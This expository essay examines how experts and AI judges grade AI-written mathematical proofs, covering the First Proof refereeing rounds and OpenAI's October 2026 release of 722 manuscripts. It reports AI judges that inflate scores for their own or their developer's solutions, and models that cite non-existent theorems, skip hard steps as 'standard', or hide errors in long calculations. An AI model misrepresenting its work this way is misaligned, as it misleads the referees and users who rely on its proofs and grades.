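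Kappa removes some of these differences. If the twice-graded proofs in the Open Proof Corpus had the same 43% pass rate as the rest, kappa for its judges would be about 0.80, near the top of the range that Nader and colleagues found for graduate proofs. This comparison is fairer than most because both figures are for verdicts of correct or incorrect. The 0.76 from the USAMO study is not comparable because it is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

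Experts may well agree less as problems get harder, but these studies cannot show that, because the research mathematicians both graded harder work and lacked the detailed marking scheme that the USAMO experts had. A fair test would have the same judges grade easy and hard proofs on the same scale, with the same aids.

### AI judges compared with experts

Researchers hope that AI judges can take over some of this work, so most of these projects also compared AI grades with human ones. The first AI judges did poorly. In the 2025 USAMO test, Petrov and colleagues gave three AI judges the marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the human judges gave them 0.9. The more capable o4-mini came closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models, giving them about 41% more points.

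Later models did much better at the simpler task of calling a proof correct or incorrect. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time, and a majority vote over five attempts matched it 90.8% of the time. Two human judges agreed with each other about as often. Dekoninck and colleagues had models judge both their own proofs and other models' proofs, and most were less accurate on their own. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of the other models' proofs.

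A grader can be accurate on a mixed collection of proofs and still perform poorly on hard problems. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, GPT-5 judged 48 proofs of two hard USAMO problems. All 48 proofs contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them, so its accuracy was 85% even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither showing GPT-5 a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five judgements fixed this.

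#### Averages and single proofs

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, report a much closer match between AI and human grades. They built an automatic grader on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a reference solution and grading guidelines. The grader and human experts marked the same 840 solutions, written by 14 models for the 60 olympiad-style problems in IMO-ProofBench. The models' average marks from the grader and from the experts correlated at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

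These correlations compare averages over 30 problems, which hide most of the errors on individual proofs. If the grader typically differs from the human mark by two points, and its errors are independent and as often too high as too low, its average over 30 problems will typically be off by only about 0.4 points. The models' scores on the advanced problems also ranged so widely, from 3% to 66%, that errors of this size hardly affect the ranking.

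Grading individual proofs was much harder. Luong and colleagues also asked AI models to sort 1,000 expert-graded proofs into four categories (correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect) without a reference solution or guidelines. The categories were about equally common, so guessing would get about 25% right, and the best model got 54%. Even with a reference solution, the automatic grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors or was too harsh on correct but unconventional solutions. A tool like this can reasonably be used to rank models, but a person still needs to check the grade it gives a particular proof.

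The newer USAMO study found a similar gap. The two experts had reached a weighted kappa of 0.76 with each other. None of the 14 models that Ospanov and colleagues tested on the 48 solutions reached 0.70 with the experts' agreed marks, even when given the marking scheme and reference solution. Without those aids, the best model reached 0.53.

Repeating the grading hardly helped. Google's Gemini 3 Pro marked each solution 16 times and gave the same mark every time on 38 of the 48, but its majority mark was about as far from the experts' as a single attempt. The paper's main results give Gemini's marks as 1.38 points too lenient on average, but an appendix gives them as 1.38 points too strict. Most of the examples the paper describes in detail show leniency. In one, an early definition is wrong and the rest of the proof depends on it. The experts gave the solution 0, but Gemini's most common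 mark was 6 because it still gave full credit for the later steps.

### When an AI judge and an expert disagree

All these comparisons treat the human grade as correct, so an AI judge is marked wrong when it notices an error the expert missed. If experts misgrade 5% of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, a perfect judge would match them only 95% of the time. GPT-5 matches them 89.3% of the time. If its mistakes are also independent of theirs, it misgrades about 6% of the proofs, and the human is at fault in about 44% of their disagreements. But if GPT-5 tends to miss the same flaws as the experts, its error rate is higher than 6%.

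Some disagreements arise because graders apply different standards to the same error, not because either side missed it. The experts gave one altered USAMO solution 5 out of 7 because an index in a sum was off by one. Gemini 3 Pro gave it 7 in all 16 attempts, and in at least one it identified the error but treated it as a typo. In other cases, it is unclear who was right. Nader and colleagues' AI judge accepted none of the very long answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced when reasoning step by step, while the human graders accepted 18% on average. The judge may have lost track of valid arguments, or the graders may have been too generous to text they could hardly follow.

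Researchers can examine the cases where the expert and the AI disagree. But to estimate how many errors both miss, they would have to give a random sample of the accepted proofs to specialists with much more time.

### Errors in expert-written answer keys

Many tests avoid grading proofs by comparing an AI model's final answer with an answer key. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, works this way. Checking only the answer makes grading faster and more consistent, but gives credit to models that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. When Dekoninck and colleagues required a valid proof as well as a correct answer on a set of competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

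The answer key may also be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects. Schmitt and colleagues cite a July 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The estimate covers only those two subjects and does not extend to the exam's mathematics questions or to FrontierMath. If the estimate is right, a model that answered every chemistry and biology question correctly would score only about 70% on them.

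Reviewing an answer key is also grading, and reviewers can miss errors too. Before a question enters IMProofBench, a second mathematician checks the author's solution. According to the invitation, this should usually take 10 to 30 minutes. That is enough time to catch an ambiguous question or an obvious mistake, but perhaps not a subtle error in a research-level argument.

Mistakes in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose that 5% of a key's answers are wrong, independently of which questions a model gets right. About 7% of the apparent failures are then errors in the key for a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly, compared with about half for a model that answers 95% correctly. The questions that the stronger model appears to fail are therefore a good place to look for mistakes in the key.

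## First Proof: specialists referee AI solutions to unpublished problems

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. The referees know a solution exists, and the AI systems can't find it online. The organisers held three rounds in 2026 and changed the grading each time.

### February: grading by discussion

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system and post the results. The organisers set no formal grading scheme, but said that only an expert could assess the answers, because a question may have more than one correct proof or counterexample.

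The models often gave confident wrong answers. According to The Sociable, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced proofs for all ten problems in the organisers' own tests, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI put forward six solutions after its unreleased models had worked for a week alongside mathematicians from the relevant fields. Even so, other mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six, and OpenAI withdrew its confidence in one solution.

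The amount of text was also a problem. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimates in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models together solved perhaps eight problems, but also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". The article describes models that cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. The organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. For the next round, they founded a non-profit, ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees.

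### The June protocol

Nature described the June round as the first test to combine formal grading by mathematicians with research-level problems that were absent from the models' training data. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians contributed ten problems, from computability theory to the geometry of Möbius bands, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. One expert checked each human proof before the organisers used the problem.

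Four AI systems each had 24 hours to attempt all ten problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times and have them check one another's work. Academic teams built ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University), the Moonshot Harness (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton). A technical fault left ProofCouncil one answer short, so there were 39 submissions.

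The contributors suggested referees, and the organisers recruited three specialists for each problem, 30 in all. The editors gave each submission an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so that referees did not know which system had written it. Two or three referees read each one at a two-day meeting at Harvard, giving the most weight to correctness, and recommended one of four verdicts:

- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreement is about style.
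- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors, which are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy has a flaw in its execution that would take significant work to fix.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two counted as a pass. Some referees asked where the boundaries lay, and the editors told them that a revision was minor, not major, if they would trust a mathematician who knows the field to correct the error without anyone reviewing the correction. The editors added that a comprehensible, mathematically correct solution should never be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

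Under this test, referees judge an error by how hard it would be to repair, which is more concrete than judging how serious it is. The verdict still depends on the referee's own ability, because a referee who immediately sees how to fill a gap will call it minor, while an equally careful colleague who can't see how may call it major.

Referees made about 100 recommendations in two days, a little over three each, while a referee for a mathematics journal often takes six months over one paper. However, the submissions were at most 12 pages long, and at least some referees had read the human solution, since their reports compare the AI's argument with it.

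First Proof chose its own referees, which made them more independent than the former medallists OpenAI used to grade its olympiad answers in 2025. Donations from AI companies, including OpenAI, helped to pay for the grading, but referees weren't told the systems' names, so they had little chance to favour a donor. Referees knew that every submission came from a machine, and without human proofs for comparison, it's impossible to tell from the results whether this made them harsher or more lenient.

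### How often referees disagreed

The editors passed 17 of the 39 submissions, five as essentially flawless and 12 with minor revisions. Six of these came from ProofCouncil, five each from the UCLA system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and one from Momus. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UCLA group, lists every referee's recommendation. Referees disagreed on the verdict for nine of the 39 submissions.

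| Problem | System | Referees' recommendations | Editors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, computability theory | ProofCouncil | flawless, minor | minor |
| 1, computability theory | UCLA | flawless, minor, minor | minor |
| 1, computability theory | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | flawless, minor | minor |
| 4, metric geometry | ProofCouncil | major, reject | reject |
| 7, combinatorial topology | ProofCouncil | flawless, flawless, minor | flawless |
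| 7, combinatorial topology | UCLA | minor, minor, major | minor |
| 7, combinatorial topology | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | flawless, minor, minor | flawless |
| 7, combinatorial topology | Momus | flawless, minor, minor | minor |
| 8, matroids | ProofCouncil | major, major, reject | reject |

The count may be seven, because the editors' written summaries describe the UCLA and ChatGPT solutions to Problem 1 as unanimous.

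Referees disagreed over whether to pass only one submission, the UCLA solution to Problem 7. Of the 83 pairs of referees who read the same submission, 81 agreed on pass or fail. Kappa is about 0.95, compared with about 0.80 for the olympiad-trained judges of the Open Proof Corpus.

That figure probably overstates how well specialists agree on difficult cases. The referees met in person and could ask one another mathematical questions, although the editors told them to make their own judgements. Many of the failures were also easy to recognise. Referees unanimously rejected 17 submissions, and at least five of the 22 failed submissions included a statement that they were incomplete. Referees recommended different verdicts on nine (41%) of the 22 submissions that they did not unanimously reject.

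The referees disagreed more about whether a passing proof contained any mistakes. First Proof's published chart separates minor revisions that concern only citations from those where the referee flagged a mathematical error or gap. In eight of the 17 passing submissions, at least one referee flagged such an error or gap and at least one other did not. Some of the flagged problems were probably harmless. In the UCLA solution to Problem 2, for instance, the step that one referee found unclear follows from a formula in linear algebra textbooks. But the eight cases suggest that the referees agreed almost perfectly on pass or fail partly because the passing categories were broad enough to include both proofs with no errors and proofs with several small ones.

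### A disputed proof about matroids

A matroid is an abstract version of the pattern of dependence among a set of vectors. Some matroids have a symmetry that reverses the order of their flats, which are the counterparts of subspaces. Problem 8 asked whether this symmetry always extends to a larger structure built from the matroid. The answer is yes, and ProofCouncil submitted an attempted proof.

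The submission's proof depends on the claim that the objects it constructs fit together in the required way, and it cites two sources for this as a known fact. The referees found that one source proves only a special case, the other is irrelevant, and the claim does not appear in the literature. They thought it was probably true, spent a long time looking for a proof, and came up with some ideas for one.

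The referees all noticed the error, and none thought it was minor, since a proof of the missing fact would certainly need review. They disagreed about whether the strategy could be saved. Two recommended major revisions, presumably because the gap looked fillable, and one recommended rejection. The editors chose rejection. In their summary, they stress that it was unclear beforehand how to fill the gap, which is close to the definition of a rejection. The choice did not affect ProofCouncil's score, because both verdicts counted as fails.

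The editors' rule that poor writing alone can't make a correct proof fail may have raised the UCLA system's score from four to five. Problem 7 asked whether a certain space, built from diagrams of crossing curves, can always be shrunk to a point. The UCLA solution gave a valid counterexample, but it was far too long and used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees took the word to mean a condition in the problem statement, and on that reading the mathematics was correct. All of them thought the text fell short of publication standards, and one recommended major revisions. The editors applied their rule and gave a verdict of minor revisions.

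The editors used their own judgement as well as the referees' recommendations. The ChatGPT and Momus solutions to Problem 7 received the same set of recommendations, but the editors called the first essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to the second because it used notation most mathematicians would consider incorrect. A single editorial verdict is easier to report than three opinions, but it adds another judgement that may also vary. First Proof published the referees' reports and the editors' reasons, so outsiders can check these decisions, which they can't do for the final marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

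### Detailed routine steps and missing hard ones

The referees repeatedly noticed that AI solutions worked through routine steps in great detail but passed over the hardest ones. Some solutions claimed that a key step followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the cited result. Abouzaid and colleagues summarise several cases.

- On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed.
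- On Problem 3, the UCLA system relied on a lemma that its sources do not appear to contain. The lemma was false, and the referees constructed a counterexample.
- Problem 5 asked whether a heat equation with random noise has at most one long-run statistical state. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as if it held for every starting condition, when it holds only for almost every one. The submission itself had called this the "key point". The editors thought a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate.

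Checking a random sample of lines is a poor way to find errors like these. If a 200-line proof has one fatal gap, a reader who carefully checks 40 random lines has an 80% chance of missing it. The journal referees' habit of going straight to the hard part suits these proofs much better, but only if the referee knows where the hard part should be.

### Estimating the errors that nobody reported

Two referees' reports on the same proof can give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many marked ones are in a second catch.

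Suppose one referee finds 6 errors, another finds 5, and 3 of the errors are the same. The second referee has found 3 of the first referee's 6, or half. If the second referee also found half of all the errors in the proof, then their 5 errors are half of the total, and the total is 10. In general,

total errors ≈ (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

which here is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. Together the referees found 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 different errors, so the estimate is that they missed 2.

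The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the second referee is no more likely to find an error the first one found than any other error. This is rarely true, because some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose a proof has 20 errors, of which 8 are conspicuous and 12 are subtle. Each referee has a 75% chance of finding each conspicuous error and a one-in-six chance of finding each subtle one. On average, each finds 8 errors, and about 4.8 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 13, which implies that the pair missed about two errors, when they actually missed about nine, nearly all of them subtle. Referees who discuss a proof before writing their reports will also have more errors in common, which lowers the estimate further.

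Some refereeing habits make the estimate too high instead. If one referee concentrates on the first half of a proof and the other on the second, they will find few errors in common. The same can happen when each stops after finding a different fatal flaw. For referees who read the whole proof, though, differences in how visible the errors are probably matter more, so the estimate is likely to be too low. It is also unstable when the numbers are small. If the two referees had found 2 errors in common instead of 3, the estimated total would have been 15, and with 4 it would have been 7.5.

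When both referees find nothing, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no estimate. A missed error does the most harm in this case, because the referees will accept the proof. An investigator could pool the reports on many similar proofs, including those where referees did find errors, but would have to assume that errors in accepted proofs were about as easy to spot as other errors.

#### A benchmark made from the reports

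In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) turned the June reports into FirstProofGradingBench, a test for AI systems that look for errors in proofs. They left out one of the four systems because its proofs contained so many errors. Of the remaining 29 submissions, they kept the 16 on which the referees agreed. The referees had called three of these essentially flawless and failed the other 13. GPT-5.5 merged the referees' comments into a list of 24 distinct errors.

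"Agreed" here means agreed that the proof was badly flawed. Comparing the benchmark with the table of recommendations shows that it includes the disputed matroid proof and the solution to Problem 4 on which referees split between major revisions and rejection. It leaves out all 13 submissions that at least one referee judged to need only minor revisions. Excluding them makes the labels more trustworthy but also removes the borderline proofs, so an AI checker that does well on the benchmark may still be poor at telling a small gap from a serious one.

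Barkallah and colleagues used it to test a method in which an AI model rewrites a proof as small modules, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and then checks the modules one at a time. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the method found 66% of the listed errors, and 77% of the errors it reported were on the list. When the model checked the original proof directly, it found 54% of the listed errors, with about the same rate of false alarms.

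The false-alarm rate is accurate only if the referees found every error. The paper treats their list as complete, so it counts any other objection from the AI as a mistake. The figures imply that the AI found about 16 of the listed errors and raised about five other objections. Suppose three of those five were real errors that the referees missed. With the referees and the AI as the two readers, the same formula gives 24 × 19 / 16, or about 28 errors, so the referees would have missed about four. A specialist could check whether the unmatched objections are real errors in far less time than it would take to referee the proofs again.

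### October: separate scores and a penalty for wrong answers

For the third round, 30 specialists met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October and graded five systems' answers to ten new problems, whose human solutions ran to at most 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the specialists again did not know which system had written each answer, but they now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. In June a single verdict had combined these. For example, all three referees asked for minor revisions to the UCLA solution to Problem 1, and a reader who saw only that verdict might have assumed that the mathematics needed work. The editors say the referees asked for revisions because the solution left out important references.

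The June referees had also objected to solutions to Problem 2 that closely followed a published paper by the problem's author without proper credit. ProofCouncil's solution reused the paper's labels and terminology without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected it immediately, but the mathematics was correct and the solution passed. A separate attribution score lets referees penalise such copying without lowering the mark for correctness.

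Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain the new scoring in *From Solvers to Research*. Scores ran from −1 to 1. An incorrect solution could receive a negative score for correctness, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result received zero. A solution passed if its referees' scores averaged at least 0.5, and solutions with small, easily corrected errors could still pass.

If a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a system gains on average only by submitting proofs that are more likely right than wrong. This scoring saves referees from reading bad proofs, and it should make their acceptances more trustworthy because a larger share of the submitted proofs would be correct. Suppose a system has five correct proofs and five wrong ones, and a referee accepts 95% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. About 90% of the accepted proofs are then correct. If the system withholds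 three of the wrong proofs, the figure rises to about 96%. The gain may be smaller in practice, because a system will tend to withhold proofs whose flaws it can see and submit those whose flaws it has missed.

Because scores are averaged, a single referee can cause a proof to fail. If two referees award full marks and the third gives −1, the average is 0.33 and the proof fails. This guards against accepting a flawed proof when only one referee has noticed a fatal error, but it also means that one mistaken objection can lead to the rejection of a correct proof.

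| System | Built on | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | mainly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Siege left some problems unanswered. The new scoring was meant to encourage systems to do this when they had no good answer. First Proof (2026) reports that each problem was solved correctly by at least one system. In June, no system had made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem. The problems and the scoring changed between the rounds, so ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine does not measure its improvement exactly.

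The other two scores, for citations and exposition, were lower. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on four problems, but about a third of its solutions had negative average scores.

Poor exposition can make the correctness score less reliable. In June, one referee called the UCLA solution to Problem 6 essentially flawless on a technical level but warned that its tangled, unmotivated arguments were "quite difficult to check line-by-line". With separate scores for correctness and exposition, researchers can now test whether referees disagree more about the correctness of badly written proofs.

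### How a known solution helps the referee

In every round, the contributors had solved the problems before any AI system tried them, so referees could reject some wrong answers without finding the false step in the proof. On Problems 1 and 8 in June, for example, Momus tried to prove that the answer was no when it was yes.

A known solution also shows which parts of a proof are hard. ProofCouncil's critic, an AI model that reviews each draft, had accepted the matroid proof that the referees later failed. To investigate, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, gave the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro in stages. Given only the proof, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended minor revisions. After seeing the human solution, it recognised that the missing piece was substantial and recommended major revisions. After reading the referees' reports, it agreed with high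 confidence that the central claim had no proof. This is one case with one model, but a human referee could easily make the same mistake, since a gap looks small to anyone who does not know how much work it takes to fill.

Knowing the solution can also prevent false rejections. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities p for which a weighted sum of random yes-or-no outcomes reaches its average with probability at least p. ProofCouncil's critic rejected every draft, but all three referees passed the final version with minor revisions, even though it settled the question for only some values of p. The human solution was also partial. It proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, while its authors suspected that the inequality holds up to 1/3 and that proving this might be as hard as a conjecture open for almost 40 years. The critic may have rejected the drafts because they were incomplete, while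 a referee who had read the human solution would know that a partial answer was a real achievement.

An AI critic's acceptance therefore can't replace a referee's. In September the UCLA group ran a new system, Ansatz, on the June problems and reported that it passed all ten. An AI verifier accepted nine solutions as complete, and the tenth was a partial answer to Problem 3. In a separate test, the group let the AI agents that proposed intermediate claims also review them, and the agents approved 828 of 831. A fresh AI verifier then rechecked 206 of the approved claims and rejected 20. Jiang and colleagues themselves distinguish these results from expert validation.

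Specialists could check the Ansatz solutions against the human ones, but readers of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October usually could not make that comparison.

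## OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The manuscripts reported results on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, which a reader can often check without following a long argument. Most of the others were general proofs.

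The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved in 199 pages that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. Other results come from many fields. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the website of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, lists 73 papers in theoretical computer science and 50 in combinatorics, including one on faster matrix multiplication.

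### How OpenAI produced and checked the manuscripts

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The release therefore covers about 9% of the problems the model tried, with claimed full solutions to about 6%. Almost all the results came from a single AI agent given a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The zeta function result was an exception. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, so a day or two of a specialist's time could cost as much as producing the proof.

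The problems missing from the release matter because they affect the base rate of flawed proofs. If the model had written 300 correct proofs and 3,700 flawed ones, and OpenAI's checks passed every correct proof and 2% of the flawed ones, 74 of the 374 published proofs, or about 20%, would be flawed. The true share may be far lower, since the model may have openly given up on many problems instead of writing flawed proofs.

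Formal verification gives much stronger protection. OpenAI had translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, gives the company's count as 300 main results, or about 42% of the 719 manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three of the original 722. A complete Lean proof rules out a false step in the logic, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release. For the zeta function result, the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition in Lean's standard mathematical library, so a reader has far less to check than the paper's 199 pages.

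That left 419 manuscripts without a Lean proof of the main result. In its introduction to the collection, OpenAI said the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

### Three withdrawals and one sign error

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

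One of the three was *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, dated 18 September. Abelian eightfolds are eight-dimensional analogues of elliptic curves, and Weil classes describe certain features of their topology. The Hodge conjecture implies that these classes are algebraic, which roughly means they come from shapes defined by polynomial equations. The manuscript offered a proof for eightfolds of one type, called split.

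A wrong sign can invalidate an entire proof. In a simplified, invented example, a proof needs the sum of two terms to be nonzero. It calculates 1 + 1 = 2, but the second term should have had a minus sign, so the sum is actually 0 and the proof fails. The surrounding prose reads equally well with either sign, so a referee has to redo the calculation or test it on a known example to find the error.

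The referees usually concentrated on surprising results, but that would not have helped much with the result about eightfolds, because the Hodge conjecture predicts it. The result may still be true.

By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at the research frontier. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the withdrawals, lists the revisions as repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and an updated citation. A spokesperson told the press that the company welcomed scrutiny and would withdraw any paper it could not fix.

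### Why the tally is not an error rate

The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the 722, and all 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4%. Neither figure measures how many manuscripts were wrong, because those with no reported error may be correct or merely unread, and nobody knows how many had been read seriously by 10 October. If readers had found the 17 by thoroughly checking 50 manuscripts, the rate among those would be 34%, but if they had checked 400, it would be about 4%.

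The number of flawed manuscripts found is thus a lower bound, and it should rise as people read more. The 17 also shouldn't be treated as a count of separate mathematical errors, because the three withdrawals came from one mistake and some of the revisions, such as the updated citation, did not correct any mathematics.

The count also depends on who chose to read what. Mathematicians turn first to famous results and problems in their own field. The zeta function paper attracted immediate attention, but it already had a Lean proof, so an error in its main argument was unlikely. An obscure, confusing manuscript with no Lean proof is more likely to contain an error and less likely to be read. If early readers mostly chose papers like the zeta function one, even the error rate among the papers they read would underestimate the rate for the whole collection. It would overestimate that rate if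 they mostly chose papers that looked suspicious.

Errors can also spread from one manuscript to another. One 62-page paper addresses Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its proof depends on two other new results in the release, so a referee who finds no fault in the 62 pages has checked only part of the argument. If each of the three proofs independently had a 95% chance of being correct, there would be about an 86% chance that all three were.

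Researchers could estimate the error rate among the 419 manuscripts without a Lean proof of the main result by having specialists closely read a random sample. If the specialists found serious errors in four of 40 manuscripts, the estimate would be 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 24%. The estimate would leave out any errors the specialists missed.

### How much refereeing the release needs

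In First Proof's June round, 30 referees spent two days on 39 submissions, or about 1.5 referee-days per submission. At that rate, refereeing 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 referee-days.

This is a low estimate, because the June submissions were at most 12 pages long and the problems had known solutions. However, Lean proofs could lower the total by saving referees much of the work on some manuscripts. The table shows how the total changes under different assumptions. The average length in the third row and the reading time in the fourth are invented.

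| Assumption | Referee-days |
|---|---|
| All 722 manuscripts at the June rate | about 1,100 |
| Only the 419 without a Lean proof of the main result, at the June rate | about 650 |
| All 722, if they average 36 pages and take three times as long as in June | about 3,300 |
| All 722, with two referees spending ten full days on each | about 14,400 |

The last figure is about 65 years of full-time work for one person. Even that much time may be too little for the longest papers, since reading 199 pages in ten days means covering about 20 pages of new mathematics a day.

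One specialist's reaction suggests that the June rate is much too fast for this material. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short responses from mathematicians, Henry Wilton names three problems on the list that he cares about and says there are at least ten more. He expects that checking and digesting all of their proofs will take months. A June referee produced a report about every 0.6 days, and at that rate one person could read 13 short proofs in about eight days.

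The total is hard to manage because most mathematicians can judge only a few of the manuscripts. Recruiting three specialists per problem, as First Proof did, would mean filling 1,116 places for the 372 problems. Many of those places would go to the same people, because the problems cluster in certain fields. Xiaolei Wu, another contributor to the collection, looked at the group theory section and found that it included almost all the major open problems in his field.

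Suppose a narrow field has 15 of the manuscripts and each needs two referees for ten days each, or 300 referee-days in total. If 20 people in the field can referee them, each has to spend 15 days, which takes 30 weeks at half a day a week. If only five people can, each has to spend 60 days, which takes more than two years at the same rate.

### Admiration, and complaints about who does the checking

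The model's results astonished many mathematicians. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who proved the zeta function result would receive "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). Roman Sauer recognised an unusual technique of his own in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. The technique replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

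These reactions are informative about the ideas in the papers, but they came within three days of the release and are not referee reports. A specialist can quickly see that a proof uses a clever method without knowing whether every step holds. Wilton had not yet read any of the papers in detail, but thought the quality of the writing varied wildly.

Wilton mainly objected to how OpenAI had published the results. The company had named no authors and submitted nothing to journals, so the usual system for finding referees did not apply. He also objected that it had not explained how it chose the problems or how often the model failed. The total of about 4,000 attempted problems partly addresses the last objection, but it doesn't show how often the model produced a convincing proof that turned out to be wrong, which would be more useful to a referee deciding how suspicious to be.

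Readers also could not ask the model that wrote these proofs to explain an unclear step, as journal referees ask authors to do, because outsiders had no access to it. TechSpot reports that OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

The Association for Human Mathematics, a campaign group of professional mathematicians, opposed the release. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Terence Tao reposted on his blog, calls the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The group also complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work.

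The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) found that last complaint absurd. In *The Mathocalypse*, he imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy demanding to know who had asked Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught genius he brought to Cambridge, to prove his strange new identities. Aaronson expects mathematicians to find many uses for the ideas in the papers once they understand them, though he also wants AI companies to behave better towards the field. The comparison with Ramanujan answers the claim that unrequested mathematics has no value, but it does not settle who should check the proofs. It also ignores the difference in volume, since one person could not have sent Hardy hundreds of long proofs in a single evening.

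An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI helped assemble took a position between these two. The group called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*. A week before the release, it had published guidelines based on comments from hundreds of researchers. OpenAI said it followed the group's advice on publication, but it rejected a request to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, saying it needed such tests to develop better tools for science.

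### ProofForum and organised public checking

Two weeks before the release, Marco Trombetti, a mathematician at the University of Naples, had proposed a public website for such checking (Trombetti, 2026, *ProofForum*). People would post AI-written proofs, and others would look for gaps, suggest repairs, point out that a result is already known, or certify that a proof appears correct. The site would also show which problems AI systems had already tried, so that researchers would not pay to repeat the same attempts.

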